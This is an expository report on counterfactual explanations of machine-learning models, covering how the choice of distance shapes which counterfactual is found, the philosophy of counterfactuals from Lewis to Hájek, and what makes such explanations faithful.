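# Which notion of closeness makes a counterfactual explanation of a model faithful

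## Counterfactual explanations and why they need a distance

A counterfactual explanation explains one output of a machine-learning model by showing an altered input, close to the original, for which the model gives a different output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives an example that later papers often repeat. A bank refuses a loan to someone with an annual income of £30,000 and explains that it would have offered the loan had the income been £45,000. The applicant learns one fact about the model's behaviour but nothing about its inner workings.

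Searching for the closest altered input requires a distance, which is a rule for measuring how large a change to an input is. Two distances can select different inputs for the same model and applicant, so the same refusal can be explained by low income under one distance and by low savings under another. Whether either explanation is faithful, meaning that it correctly conveys what the model relies on, therefore depends partly on a distance that the person running the search chooses and the applicant never sees.

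### Classifiers and decision boundaries

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. It might sort loan applications into approved and refused, or photographs into cats and dogs. In machine learning, engineers choose a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and a training procedure tunes the weights on labelled examples until the formula's outputs mostly match the labels. The resulting rule can be very hard to understand. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from only three facts about each student, and even that network had 941 weights.

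A classifier receives each input as a vector, an ordered list of numbers with one entry per feature. The features might be a loan applicant's income and savings, or the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. A vector with two entries is a point on graph paper, and a vector with a million entries is a point in a million-dimensional space. The classifier divides this space into regions by class, and the border between regions of different classes is the decision boundary.

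An invented loan model with two features is enough to see all of this at work. It computes

$$\text{score} = \text{income} + 2 \times \text{savings}$$

with both amounts in units of £10,000, and approves the loan when the score is at least 4. The applicant has an income of £10,000 and savings of £10,000. That makes the input vector (1, 1) and the score 3, so the model refuses. With income along the horizontal axis and savings along the vertical one, the decision boundary is the straight line from (4, 0) to (0, 2), and the applicant's point lies just below it. Here the explained model, meaning the model whose output needs explaining, is simple enough for anyone to check what it relies on: both features, with a pound of savings counting for twice as much as a pound of income.

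A counterfactual is valid if it changes the model's output as stated. Guidotti, in *Counterfactual Explanations and How to Find Them*, writes this condition as *b*(*x*′) ≠ *b*(*x*), where *b* is the classifier, *x* the original input and *x*′ the altered one. Anyone with access to the model can check this by running it on *x*′. For the loan applicant, an income of £20,000 with the same savings is a valid counterfactual because the score rises to 2 + 2 = 4, but an income of £15,000 is not because the score rises only to 3.5.

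A valid counterfactual supports only a narrow claim about a model. In the general form that Wachter and colleagues gave it, the model returned a certain score because certain variables had certain values, and it would have returned a different score if those variables had taken other values and all the rest had stayed the same. They adapted this from the theory of knowledge, where philosophers ask whether a person would still hold a belief if some fact were different. Someone might trust a neighbour only because the neighbour is a Capricorn. They would not trust the neighbour without that star sign, but this is a fact about the believer and has no bearing on whether Capricorns deserve trust. Similarly, a counterfactual explanation can be correct about a model whose rule is foolish or unjust.

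### The search for the nearest counterfactual

The usual way to find a counterfactual is to treat it as an optimisation problem. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, put the problem in its simplest form:

$$\underset{x'}{\arg\min}\; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') = y'$$

Here *f* is the model being explained, *y*′ is the desired output and *d* is the distance. The search returns the input nearest to *x* among those that give the desired output.

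A computer cannot easily handle a hard condition of this kind when *f* is a neural network, so Wachter and colleagues turned the condition into a penalty:

$$\underset{x'}{\arg\min}\; \max_{\lambda}\; \lambda\,(f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x')$$

The first term grows as the output gets further from its target, and the second grows as *x*′ gets further from *x*. λ sets the weight of the first term. In practice, the procedure solves for *x*′, then raises λ and solves again until the output is close enough to the target.

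The loan model shows why λ has to rise. Suppose that only income may change, by *t* units, that *f* is the score with a target of 4, and that the distance is *t*². The search then minimises λ(1 − *t*)² + *t*², which is lowest at *t* = λ/(λ + 1). With λ = 1 the search adds half a unit of income and stops at a score of 3.5, which is still a refusal. With λ = 9 it reaches 3.9 and with λ = 99 it reaches 3.99, approaching 4 as λ grows. *Rethinking Distance Metrics for Counterfactual Explainability* (Williams, Katakkar and colleagues, 2024) points out that much later work keeps the weight fixed and attaches it to the distance instead. With a fixed weight of 0.25 on the distance, the same search on the loan model stops at 3.8. The result is close to the applicant but invalid, so a careful user runs the model on *x*′ before reporting anything.

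For a neural network, the optimiser that trained the weights can also run this search by keeping the weights fixed and changing the input. It can get stuck at a local optimum that isn't the best overall, so Wachter and colleagues ran it from several random starting points and kept the best result. They suggested offering the other results as alternative explanations.

Wachter and colleagues named the work of David Martens and Foster Provost, who deleted words from web pages until a classifier stopped labelling the pages "adult", as the closest precursor to their own search. Guidotti connects the problem to the older one of inverse classification, which also looks for changes to an input that alter its predicted class. Browne and Swift observe that researchers had been solving formally the same problem since 2014 to produce adversarial examples, inputs with slight and often invisible changes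 that make a model misclassify them. Many more methods appeared after 2017. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2020) lists more than fifty papers, most of which look for some version of the nearest counterfactual under extra constraints.

### The legal purpose

Wachter and colleagues were responding to a legal dispute. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions about people, and lawyers disagreed about whether it gave those people a right to an explanation. Wachter and colleagues argued that it gave no binding right, since the word "explanation" appears only in a recital, which has no legal force. They proposed that organisations offer counterfactuals anyway, to help people understand a decision, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what to change to get a different result. A counterfactual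 could be given without the company disclosing its model or the applicant having to follow the mathematics. Wachter and colleagues conceded that it would not be enough on its own where people need to know how the system works.

In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union endorsed a similar kind of explanation. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the customer is entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied. One appropriate way to give it could be to state how far a change in the personal data would have led to a different result. The court did not specify which of the changes that would have altered the result a company should report.

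### Advice and diagnosis

Later authors have separated the three purposes. Karimi and colleagues imagine a 28-year-old software engineer whom a bank has refused a mortgage. She may want a diagnosis of why the bank refused her, or advice on how to get the mortgage in future. A diagnosis requires only the relation between the model's inputs and outputs, while advice also requires knowledge of the world she will act in: which features she can change, what each change would require of her, and what else would change along with them.

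Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, illustrate the gap with a credit model that uses income and length of employment. An applicant is told that a higher income would have secured the credit, and so takes a better-paid job. Changing jobs reduces their length of employment, so they may still be refused. Another applicant stays in the same job and waits for a raise. Both features then increase, so this applicant needs a smaller increase in income than the explanation stated. For this reason, research on advice, called algorithmic recourse, has moved away from nearest counterfactuals. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) objects that they give people a destination without a route, and *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) describes a shift towards the actions that would achieve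 the result with the least effort.

Diagnosing a model often requires looking at features that advice has to leave out. An applicant can't act on learning that a different birthplace would have secured the loan, but that fact may matter more than anything else to someone auditing the model. Good advice can also be a poor diagnosis. Barocas and colleagues warn that an applicant told only about an easily corrected near miss might never learn which features counted most against her.

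Contesting a past decision is closer to diagnosis, and it raises a doubt about the rule of choosing the smallest change. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, describe Kenji, a rejected job applicant. He would have been hired with one more year of experience, which is the minimal change by the chosen measure. He would also have been hired if he were white. Huang and Grote argue that Kenji may rely on the second counterfactual even though it is not minimal, because the measure that ranks it lower is itself open to dispute. A search that returned only the nearest counterfactual would have omitted the one about race.

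The rest of this report treats counterfactuals as a tool for diagnosis and judges a distance by whether the counterfactuals found with it reveal what the explained model relies on. An explanation can reveal this and still be useless as advice.

### Many valid changes, one reported

The loan applicant needs one more point. If income changes by *a* units and savings by *b* units, the new score is 3 + *a* + 2*b*, so the applicant reaches the boundary whenever *a* + 2*b* = 1. Every value of *a* has a value of *b* that satisfies this equation, so there are infinitely many valid counterfactuals. Here are five of them.

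| Change in income | Change in savings | New input | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| +£10,000 | none | (2, 1) | 4 |
| none | +£5,000 | (1, 1.5) | 4 |
| +£5,000 | +£2,500 | (1.5, 1.25) | 4 |
| −£10,000 | +£10,000 | (0, 2) | 4 |
| +£30,000 | −£10,000 | (4, 0) | 4 |

Every row is true of the model. An applicant who saw only the first would blame the refusal on income, and one who saw only the second would blame it on savings. The last two rows make odd explanations because each worsens one of the applicant's features, but they are as valid as the others. The ranking of the rows comes entirely from the distance *d*, since nothing in the score formula ranks one above another.

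Wachter and colleagues found that the choice of distance changed the counterfactual for their law-school network, which took a student's earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race as inputs. The network predicted an above-average result for one white student with a grade average of 3.7 and an exam score of 48. They searched for the nearest student with a predicted result of exactly average. Using the plain sum of squared differences as the distance gave an exam score of 45.9 and a grade average of −1.6, which no student can have. With the same network, they then rescaled each feature by how much it varies among students and summed the absolute differences instead. This left the grade average at 3.7 and lowered the exam score to 32.4.

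They preferred the second distance partly because it favours sparse counterfactuals, which change few features and are easier to state and understand. Sparsity differs from a small total change, as Guidotti notes, and either can be called "minimal". For example, raising a yearly income from $12,000 to $15,000 changes one feature, while clearing a debt and acquiring a car changes two. In the table above, the first two rows are sparse and the third is not, although only the third mentions both of the features the model uses.

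A model may depend on a feature that a counterfactual leaves unchanged, as the law-school network also shows. For both of the black students in the published sample, the nearest counterfactual under the sparse distance changed their race to white as well as their exam score. For the three white students, it changed only the exam score. Someone who saw only a white student's explanation could easily conclude that the network ignored race. Wachter and colleagues point out that a counterfactual that changes race is evidence that the decision depended on it, but that the lack of such a change is not evidence that the decision was independent of race.

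The distances in use differ in what they count as a change. The simplest compare raw input values, such as amounts in pounds or pixel brightnesses. Others compare positions in a generator's latent space, the compressed coordinates from which a separate generative model produces realistic inputs. A distance can also compare the internal activations that the explained model computes from each input. Distances over named attributes measure changes only in properties that people have words for, such as "smiling" or "income". A distance between texts may count the words that differ. A distance based on a structural causal model, a set of equations for how each variable arises from its causes, need not count a rise in savings that merely follows from a rise in income as a second change.

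## What "closest" means in the philosophy of counterfactuals

Philosophers compared alternatives by closeness about fifty years before Wachter and colleagues used the idea to explain a model's outputs. They wanted to know what makes a sentence of the form "if A had been so, C would have been so" true. A, the antecedent, is usually false, so nobody can check the sentence by looking at what happened. Robert Stalnaker (1968) and David Lewis (1973) proposed checking it against possible worlds, which are complete ways everything might have been.

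On Stalnaker's account, the counterfactual "if A were true, C would be true" is true if C holds in the world most similar to the actual world where A holds. Lewis requires that some world where both A and C hold be closer to the actual world than any world where A holds and C does not. Both count the counterfactual as trivially true if A is impossible. *Counterfactuals and Explanation* (Kment, 2006) quotes Lewis's opening example, that kangaroos would topple over if they had no tails. This is about worlds where kangaroos have no tails but which otherwise resemble ours as much as possible. A world where tailless kangaroos had also evolved another way to balance would differ from ours more than necessary.

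*Adequate and fair explanations* (2020) applies this to a classifier by treating each possible input as a world and the distance between inputs as the similarity relation. The actual world is the input the model received. For the loan applicant at (1, 1), one counterfactual is "if your income had been £20,000, the model would have approved the loan". If distance is the sum of the changes in each feature, the nearest input with that income is (2, 1), with savings unchanged. The score there is 4, so the counterfactual is true.

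### Ties and missing minima

Stalnaker assumed that there is always exactly one closest A-world, and Lewis objected that there can be several or none. The standard example of a tie is "if Bizet and Verdi had been compatriots" (Hájek 2025, *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals*). Bizet was French and Verdi Italian, and a world where both are French seems no closer than one where both are Italian. Lewis requires C to hold in all the closest A-worlds, so for him it is false that both would have been French, and true only that both would have been French or both Italian. Stalnaker later allowed an arbitrary choice among the tied worlds, but called a sentence indeterminate if its truth depends on that choice. On either view, no single tied world can be presented as what would have happened.

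The loan model produces ties easily. Suppose incomes vary twice as much among applicants as savings do, and the search measures distance by dividing each change by the spread of that feature and adding the results, as Wachter and colleagues preferred. An extra £10,000 of income is then exactly as far from the original application as an extra £5,000 of savings, and so is every mix of the two that just reaches the boundary. A search that returns one input will pick one of these, perhaps because of where it started.

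The limit assumption is that there is always a closest A-world. Lewis's counterexample is "if I were over 7 feet tall". A height of 7 feet 1 inch is close to his actual height, 7 feet and half an inch is closer, and so on without end. The assumption holds in the loan model only because the model approves at a score of *at least* 4. If the rule were *more than* 4 and only income could change, an extra £11,000 would be enough, £10,100 would be closer, £10,010 closer still, and there would be no nearest counterfactual.

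Lewis worded his condition to work without a closest world, but Hájek argues that this leads to a contradiction. For every positive whole number *n*, Lewis's condition makes it true that if a person had been over 7 feet tall, they would have been less than 7 feet and 1/*n* of an inch. Together, these counterfactuals rule out every height above 7 feet. Hájek concludes that Lewis should have accepted the limit assumption.

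In practice the problem is small, because computers store numbers to a limited precision and money comes in pennies. But if the loan rule requires an income strictly above £20,000 and the search works in pennies, the search will report that the applicant needed £20,000.01, where the extra penny comes from the currency rather than the model. With yes-or-no features, a common choice is the Hamming distance, which counts how many features differ between two inputs. Aguilera-Ventura, Herzig and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Reasoning via Grounded Distance*, note that this distance always satisfies the limit assumption.

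A subtler problem remains when the minimum exists. Hájek changes Lewis's antecedent to "if I were at least 7 feet tall", and the same ordering then implies that Lewis would have been exactly 7 feet tall. Similarly, the nearest approved input for the loan applicant always has a score of exactly 4. Real approved applicants have many different scores, so the 4 comes from minimising the distance.

### Which similarities count

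In 1975, Kit Fine showed that closeness cannot mean overall resemblance. Plausibly, if President Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust. But a world where he presses it and the signal fails resembles ours much more than a world where he presses it and the missiles launch. If closeness meant overall resemblance, we would have to conclude that pressing the button would have done almost nothing.

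Lewis replied in 1979 that counterfactuals use a special kind of similarity, with these priorities in descending order:

1. Avoid big, widespread violations of the laws of nature.
2. Make the region of space and time that matches the actual world perfectly as large as possible.
3. Avoid even small, local violations of law.
4. Give little or no weight to approximate match, even on things that matter greatly to people.

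Kment applies these priorities to the Nixon case, assuming that the laws are deterministic and the missile system is reliable. The closest worlds match ours perfectly until shortly before Nixon presses the button. Then a small violation of law, which Lewis calls a miracle, leads him to press it, perhaps by making a few extra neurons fire in his brain. After that, everything follows the laws and the missiles fly. A second small miracle could stop the signal in the wire, but the button would still carry a fingerprint and light would still carry an image of the act out of the room. The later history would then match ours only approximately, which counts for almost nothing under the fourth priority, while the extra miracle counts against such a world under the third. Removing every trace would restore a perfect match, but it would take a widespread miracle, which the first priority rules out.

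Kment accepts much of this but argues that even a perfect match sometimes does nothing to make a world closer. Suppose a sealed box runs a lottery. Inside it, a random device sends a signal to either device A or device B, and whichever receives the signal draws the winning ticket at random. The signal goes to A, which draws number 17. There is no reason to think 17 would still have won if the signal had gone to B. Yet a world where B also draws 17 matches ours perfectly outside the box from then on, so Lewis's second priority ranks it closer than a world where B draws another number.

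Now suppose that someone watching on television had turned down an offer of ticket 17. Most people Kment asked agreed that this person would have won by buying it, which assumes that 17 would still have been drawn. So 17 winning in both worlds counts toward their closeness here, but not in the case where the signal is rerouted. Kment attributes the difference to the fact that buying the ticket leaves the causes of the draw unchanged, while rerouting the signal replaces them. Kment proposes, as an approximation that needs more work, that a fact that holds in two worlds makes them closer if and only if it has the same explanation in both.

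The principle affects how to measure distance between loan applications. If the applicant saves a fixed share of income, savings of £10,000 with a higher income would need a different explanation, such as an expensive year. The unchanged savings at (2, 1) would then not count towards that input's closeness. Structural causal models express this idea as equations.

### Hájek's case against "most" and "similar"

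Hájek thinks that adjusting the weights cannot save the approach, and he objects separately to "most" and to "similar" in the phrase "most similar". His objection to "most" applies to any ordering of worlds. Most people he asked judged "if we were in Rome or Baghdad, we would be in Italy" to be false, because Baghdad is not in Italy. But if Rome is easier to reach, the closest worlds are all Rome-worlds, and the sentence comes out true. The approach ignores the Baghdad-worlds because it considers only the closest worlds, and ordering worlds by something other than similarity would only change which ones it ignores.

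On the word "similar", Hájek considers an atom of radioactive tritium that did not decay last year and asks when it would have decayed if it had done so during the year. Under Lewis's second priority, the closest world is the one that matches ours for longest, so the atom would have decayed at the last possible moment. But the chance of decay is highest at the start of the year and falls steadily, so the last second of the year is the least probable time for the decay.

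Hájek proposes replacing similarity with chance. On his account, "if A had been so, C would have been so" is true when the chance of C given A, shortly before the time of A, was exactly 1. By this standard, "if the cup had been released, it would have fallen" is false, because an updraught might have caught it. Hájek accepts this result and calls the sentence approximately true. Others who share the approach, such as Hannes Leitgeb, require only a very high chance.

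The Rome and Baghdad case applies directly to models, because a report of only the nearest change omits every other change that would also have altered the output. The move to chance helps less with diagnosis, because the probability that an approved applicant has a given income and savings depends on who applies for loans as well as on the model's rule. A lender could change these probabilities by advertising to richer people, without changing its model.

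### Two jobs for closeness

In all these debates, someone supplies the antecedent, and closeness helps to decide whether the counterfactual is true. If the antecedent gives a value for every feature of a deterministic classifier, only one input fits, so there is nothing to rank by closeness and running the model settles the question. For example, if the model's only features are income and savings, Lewis, Kment and Hájek would have no reason to disagree about its output for an income of £20,000 and savings of £10,000.

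Explanation methods instead use closeness to find the explanation's antecedent. Buijsman (2026) describes them as calculating the nearest alternative input for which the system returns a different output. In Lewis's terms, the search starts from "if the output had been different" and uses closeness to work out what the input would have been, which is reasoning backwards from an effect to its cause.

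Lewis's default ordering gives an unwelcome answer to that backward question, because it puts perfectly matching a long stretch of history ahead of avoiding a small miracle. So the closest world where the bank approves the applicant would be one where income and savings stay the same and a tiny fault in the bank's computer changes the output. "If the bank had approved you, your income would have been higher" would then be false.

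People do sometimes reason backwards, though, and Kment retells an example from the philosopher Frank Jackson. A man called Frank is in a tenth-floor room with no safety net below the window. It seems right to say that if he jumped he would be badly hurt. Frank replies that he is sensible and would never jump without first putting up a net, so if he jumped he would be fine. After this explanation, his claim can seem right too. Lewis agreed that context can override the default in this way. Frank holds his own good sense fixed and lets the circumstances change to fit it, much as a counterfactual search holds the model fixed. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2023) develops a formal version of such reasoning.

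The sentence given to the applicant is again a conditional from input to outcome: with an income of £20,000, the model would have approved the loan. This is true whichever distance is used. The sentence also implies that, of all the changes that would have led to approval, this is the one worth hearing about, and that implication depends on the distance.

A person who already has a question can skip the search. Someone who suspects discrimination, for example, can supply the antecedent directly by asking about the same application with a different race. Huang and Grote doubt that "minimal change" has any sensible general definition, and they propose a test that does without it. Under their test, a counterfactual counts if it changes a feature the decision should not have used, and if the decision's dependence on that feature is robust enough to justify a review. But someone has to list the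 suspect features in advance, and testing them takes much more work as the list grows.

### Reporting every nearest change

Computer scientists have recently applied the closest-world account to classifiers in full, ties included. Liu and Lorini (2021), in *A Unified Logical Framework for Explanations in Classifier Systems*, built a logic for classifiers with yes-or-no inputs, in which every possible input is a state and counterfactual sentences have exact truth conditions. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, build on this logic and define a closest-world explanation as a statement that covers every input in the set

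$$E(x) = \{\,x' : f(x') \neq f(x) \ \text{ and } \ d(x, x') = d_{\min}\,\}$$

where *d* is the Hamming distance and *d*<sub>min</sub> is the smallest distance from *x* to any input with a different output.

Their running example is a classifier with three yes-or-no features. It outputs 1 if *x*₁ and *x*₂ are both 1, or if *x*₃ is 1, and otherwise it outputs 0. The input is (1, 0, 0), so the output is 0. Three inputs lie one change away:

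| Change | New input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ to 0 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| *x*₂ to 1 | (1, 1, 0) | 1 |
| *x*₃ to 1 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |

Two of them change the output, and they are equally close, so the closest-world explanation is "if *x*₂ or *x*₃ had been 1, the output would have been 1". An ordinary search returns only one of the two. Someone who hears only about *x*₂ will not learn that the model uses *x*₃, even though setting *x*₃ to 1 is enough to make the output 1 whatever the other features are.

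Even the full explanation omits *x*₁, although *x*₂ matters here only because *x*₁ is already 1. At (0, 1, 0) the model outputs 0, even though *x*₂ is 1. This does not make the explanation false, because (0, 1, 0) is two changes away and only worlds one change away count here in the closest-world account. The explanation also depends on the tie. If the distance gave slightly more weight to a change in *x*₃, *x*₃ would drop out of the explanation, as Baghdad did.

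Ties for the closest input are common and often involve many inputs. Ignatiev and colleagues took 3,755 predictions from 21 public datasets, made by models that add up the scores of many small decision trees, and tried to list every closest input that changed the prediction. Continuous features have infinitely many values, so they counted each interval between the trees' thresholds as one value. In 428 cases, the list was still incomplete after five minutes. In the rest, the number of closest inputs ranged from 1 to 17,697, with a median of 19. So in a typical case, a method that reports one nearest counterfactual under this distance leaves out about eighteen others that are equally close. Some of these may differ only in the new value they give to the same feature.

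Nobody can use an explanation with thousands of alternatives, so Ignatiev and colleagues propose a shorter kind that needs no distance. It specifies some features to change and others to keep, and guarantees the new output whatever happens to the rest. The example has two such explanations. One is to change *x*₂ to 1 and keep *x*₁ at 1, which works for any *x*₃. The other is to change *x*₃ to 1, which works for any *x*₁ and *x*₂. The first includes *x*₁, which the closest-world explanation left out. On the tree models, finding one such explanation took about two seconds on average, compared with at least 52 seconds for listing all the closest inputs. The median explanation had one feature to change and seven to keep.

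Even without a distance, a choice between explanations remains. The procedure goes through the features one at a time and drops any it can do without. In the example, if it considers *x*₂ before *x*₃, it ends with the explanation about *x*₃, and in the opposite order it ends with the one about *x*₂. The order of the features in a file therefore determines which explanation is returned, as the distance did before. Listing all the explanations would avoid this but would make the output longer. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) allows such lists by defining an explainer as a function that returns a set of counterfactuals, and it states that there is no single definition of a counterfactual.

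*Counterfactual Instances Explain Little* (White and Garcez, 2021) argues from the philosophy of science that a satisfactory explanation needs both the altered inputs and a causal equation that supports them. For the loan model that equation is the score formula, and an applicant who had it could work out every valid counterfactual without help. But people ask for counterfactuals about a large neural network mainly because nobody can give them a readable equation.

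### The charge of under-specification

*Counterfactuals Without Worlds*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, puts the general complaint in its sharpest form. The argument runs as follows.

1. An altered input that changes a classifier's output answers a syntactic question about the model, namely what it outputs for those values.
2. Anyone who offers that input as an explanation, as advice or as grounds for contesting a decision also has to answer further questions: what could have been different, why it would have mattered, and for whom.
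3. The input alone often cannot answer them. It leaves out the relevant range of alternatives, it holds fixed some features that causally depend on the ones it changes, and it detaches advice from the person and the institution that the advice is for.
4. So many counterfactual explanations are under-specified, though they need not be false.

The proposed remedy is to publish a "counterfactual contract" with each explanation. It would specify the contrast in question, the range of possibilities, the causal assumptions, the permitted actions, whether the decision rule is assumed to stay the same, and who is answerable to whom.

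The first premise is hard to dispute, so the best reply is to challenge the second and third. This reply can draw on Liu and Lorini, who point out that a classifier is a very simple causal system, in which the only dependencies run from the inputs to the output. Many disputes about causation arise only in more complex systems. A person diagnosing the loan model sets both inputs directly, so it does not matter that savings tend to follow income in real life. The model has a definite output at (2, 1) even if no real applicant has ever had those values. The complaint about detached advice doesn't apply either, because this person isn't giving advice.

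This reply works against the causal part of the third premise as long as the question is only what the model computes. It is weaker against the part about alternatives, because Liu and Lorini's own framework lets the user exclude inputs that cannot occur, such as a pregnant man, and excluding inputs can change which one is nearest. The simple structure of a classifier does not determine the distance either. Aguilera-Ventura and colleagues call the Hamming distance the "right" one for classifiers with yes-or-no inputs, because the inputs are independent of each other and people reason by changing some of them and watching the output. Independence is a good reason to count each change separately, but it does not imply that every change should count equally. For amounts of money, the Hamming distance barely distinguishes between changes, since raises of £10,000 and £1 million both change one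 feature.

Liu and Lorini also distinguish classifiers, in their sense, from neural networks, which have intermediate variables between input and output. The reply therefore applies to a neural network only when the explanation treats it as a black box.

So a weaker version of the charge holds. Two people diagnosing the loan model could agree about the contrast, the possible inputs and the causal assumptions, but still disagree about whether £10,000 of income is a bigger change than £5,000 of savings. They would therefore need to know which distance measure an explanation uses.

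### The fixed model and the open question

Lewis allows a small violation of the laws of nature so that the past can stay as it was. In a counterfactual explanation, the model takes the place of the laws but must stay fixed, because we learn nothing about the bank's rule by imagining a world where its computer malfunctions. *A Series of Unfortunate Counterfactual Events* (2020) accordingly includes a given, fixed model in its definition of a counterfactual explanation. If the bank retrains its model, the old explanation is still true of the old model, but the applicant can no longer rely on it.

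They also give good reason to think that no single similarity relation suits every question. Kment mentions a well-known pair of counterfactuals: if Julius Caesar had commanded in the Korean War, he would have used the atom bomb, or he would have used catapults. Either can sound right, depending on whether the speaker imagines Caesar with the weapons of 1950 or with his own. Similarly, a distance that suits advice to an applicant may be wrong for an audit.

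The accounts do not specify which similarities should count when the question is what a model relies on. Lewis chose weights by starting from sentences he was confident were true, such as the one about Nixon, and looking for weights that made them true. To choose a distance for explanations in the same way, researchers need models for which they already know the right answer, such as the loan model, whose whole rule fits on one line. For a neural network, they usually have to create a known answer themselves, for example by planting a feature in the training data and confirming that the network has come to depend on it.

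## What it takes to be faithful rather than merely true

Every valid counterfactual is a true statement about the explained model, whichever distance the search used. So truth cannot rank one distance above another.

Counterfactual explanations are guaranteed to be true of the model, and their defenders present this as a strength because many rival methods explain a model through a simpler approximation that can be wrong. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, replies that a method still has to select a few counterfactuals from a large set. That selection depends on some notion of which features make a difference, and the selection can misrepresent the model even if every counterfactual is true.

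### What readers infer

An applicant who is told that an income of £20,000 would have secured the loan will probably also conclude that income matters to the model, that savings do not, and that similar changes would have worked too. The explanation can be true and still mislead the applicant on any of these points.

The safest conclusion to draw from a counterfactual is that the changed features matter. Baron (2023), in *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding*, counts a feature as a cause of a model's output if some change to it, with everything else held fixed, would change that output. When a valid counterfactual changes one feature, that feature is a cause by definition. When it changes several, Baron counts the group as a cause and each feature as part of that cause. Baron concludes that counterfactuals always give some causal information.

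This definition of a part is too loose, though. Suppose the loan application also includes shoe size, which the model doesn't use. Raising income by £10,000 and shoe size by two is a valid counterfactual, and the two features together meet Baron's condition, so shoe size would count as part of a cause. A distance that leaves out shoe size doesn't prevent this, but one that increases with every changed feature does, because raising income alone is then a closer counterfactual.

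Concluding that unchanged features do not matter is much less safe, as Wachter and colleagues warned. Baron imagines a dishonest bank that designs its distance measure so that any change to race counts as larger than any other change. Race could then decide many refusals without ever appearing in an explanation.

A preference for useful advice can also hide a feature the model relied on. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh's *Explanation Hacking* (2024) describes a bank that refuses a 65-year-old a loan, mostly because of age. If the bank reports only changes the applicant can make, it will mention debt and income instead of age.

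Sullivan suggests testing an explanation by removing the features it treats as irrelevant and checking whether the decision stays the same. In the loan model, the result depends on the value that replaces the removed feature, which someone has to choose. Setting savings to zero lowers the applicant's score from 3 to 1 and the model still refuses, so savings appear irrelevant. Replacing them with £20,000, perhaps because that is the average, raises the score to 5 and the model approves.

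### One nine and three sevens

The conclusion that similar changes would also work fails most visibly with images. In *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) trained a simple neural network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, without protecting it against adversarial examples. The network was more than 90% accurate on new digits. They then took a 9 that the network labelled correctly and used three methods to turn it into a 7.

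- The search of Wachter and colleagues, which here measured distance in pixels, returned an image almost indistinguishable from the original 9.
- A method by Schut and colleagues, which looks for inputs that the network classifies with high confidence, returned something that looked like an adversarial example.
- REVISE, a method that searches the latent space of a separate generative model, returned a much more convincing 7.

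The network gave "seven" a very high probability for all three images, so all three are valid, but they suggest different things about the network. The first suggests that changes too small to notice can change its prediction from 9 to 7. The third suggests that it relies on the strokes people use to tell the digits apart. Most people would prefer the third, but those strokes may have come from REVISE's generative model. REVISE can return only images that this model can produce, so it might have returned a similar 7 for a network that relied on something else. Altmeyer and colleagues conclude that validity cannot determine which image is the most faithful.

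### Three things to be faithful to

An explanation could be faithful to the model's input-output function near the original input, to the model's internal computation, or to the model together with the world its inputs come from.

Two programs can have the same input-output function but different internal computations. One might double the savings and add the income, while another adds income and savings, then adds savings again. They always give the same score, so every counterfactual about how one responds to its inputs is also true of the other. Telling them apart requires looking inside or changing their intermediate values. In much of the literature, faithfulness means accuracy about this internal computation. Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg defined a faithful explanation as one that accurately reflects the model's true reasoning process, whereas a plausible one only has to convince people.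 *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts their account. For example, the statement that a language model is deciding to soften bad news might be convincing and still be unfaithful.

When features affect each other, whether a counterfactual is true can depend on the world as well as the model. Suppose applicants' savings always equal their income. A raise of £3,333 would then also add £3,333 to savings, and the score would reach 4. If savings stayed the same, the raise would give a score of 3.33 and the applicant would be refused. "A raise of £3,333 would have been enough" is therefore true of the model in that world, but not of the model alone.

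The causal order in a model can even be the reverse of the order in the world. Buijsman (2022), in *Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI*, considers a program that calculates a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun. The flagpole's actual height explains the shadow's length, but in the program the shadow's length explains the calculated height. Sullivan distinguishes "model-model" questions, about how an explanation represents a model, from "model-world" questions, about real phenomena. Diagnosis concerns model-model questions, but it still depends on the world in one way, because the world determines which inputs the model will receive.

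### Typical of what the model has learned

Altmeyer and colleagues define plausible and faithful counterfactuals in parallel:

$$\text{plausible: } x' \sim p(x \mid y^+) \qquad\qquad \text{faithful: } x' \sim p_\theta(x \mid y^+)$$

A counterfactual is plausible if it is typical of the real target class, and faithful if it is typical of what the model has learned about that class. The two criteria coincide only if the model has learned the class well.

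A classifier does not normally generate inputs, so Altmeyer and colleagues build the second distribution from the raw score it computes for the target class. They treat an input's probability as proportional to the exponential of that score. To draw samples, they start from random noise and repeatedly adjust it towards a higher score, adding a little randomness at each step. A counterfactual's unfaithfulness is its average distance from these samples. They acknowledge that this measure itself requires a choice of distance. It also cannot be used on decision trees, because it needs the model's gradients, which show how the output responds to tiny changes in each input, and decision trees do not have them.

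The loan model shows how much this definition differs from closeness. Suppose we use its score as the raw score for "approved", and income and savings each range from zero to £100,000. The samples then average about £90,000 in income and £95,000 in savings, because a higher score always counts as more typical. By this standard, an input that only just reaches a score of 4 is a poor explanation.

The definition does not refer to the original input. It describes what an approved applicant looks like according to the model, which is useful, but it does not explain why the model refused this one. Closeness is only a separate penalty in ECCCo, the search algorithm Altmeyer and colleagues built, and they report that closeness tends to conflict with both faithfulness and plausibility. The definition also allows changes that have no effect on the decision, such as a different shoe size. Because the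 model ignores shoe size, every shoe size is equally typical of its approved applicants.

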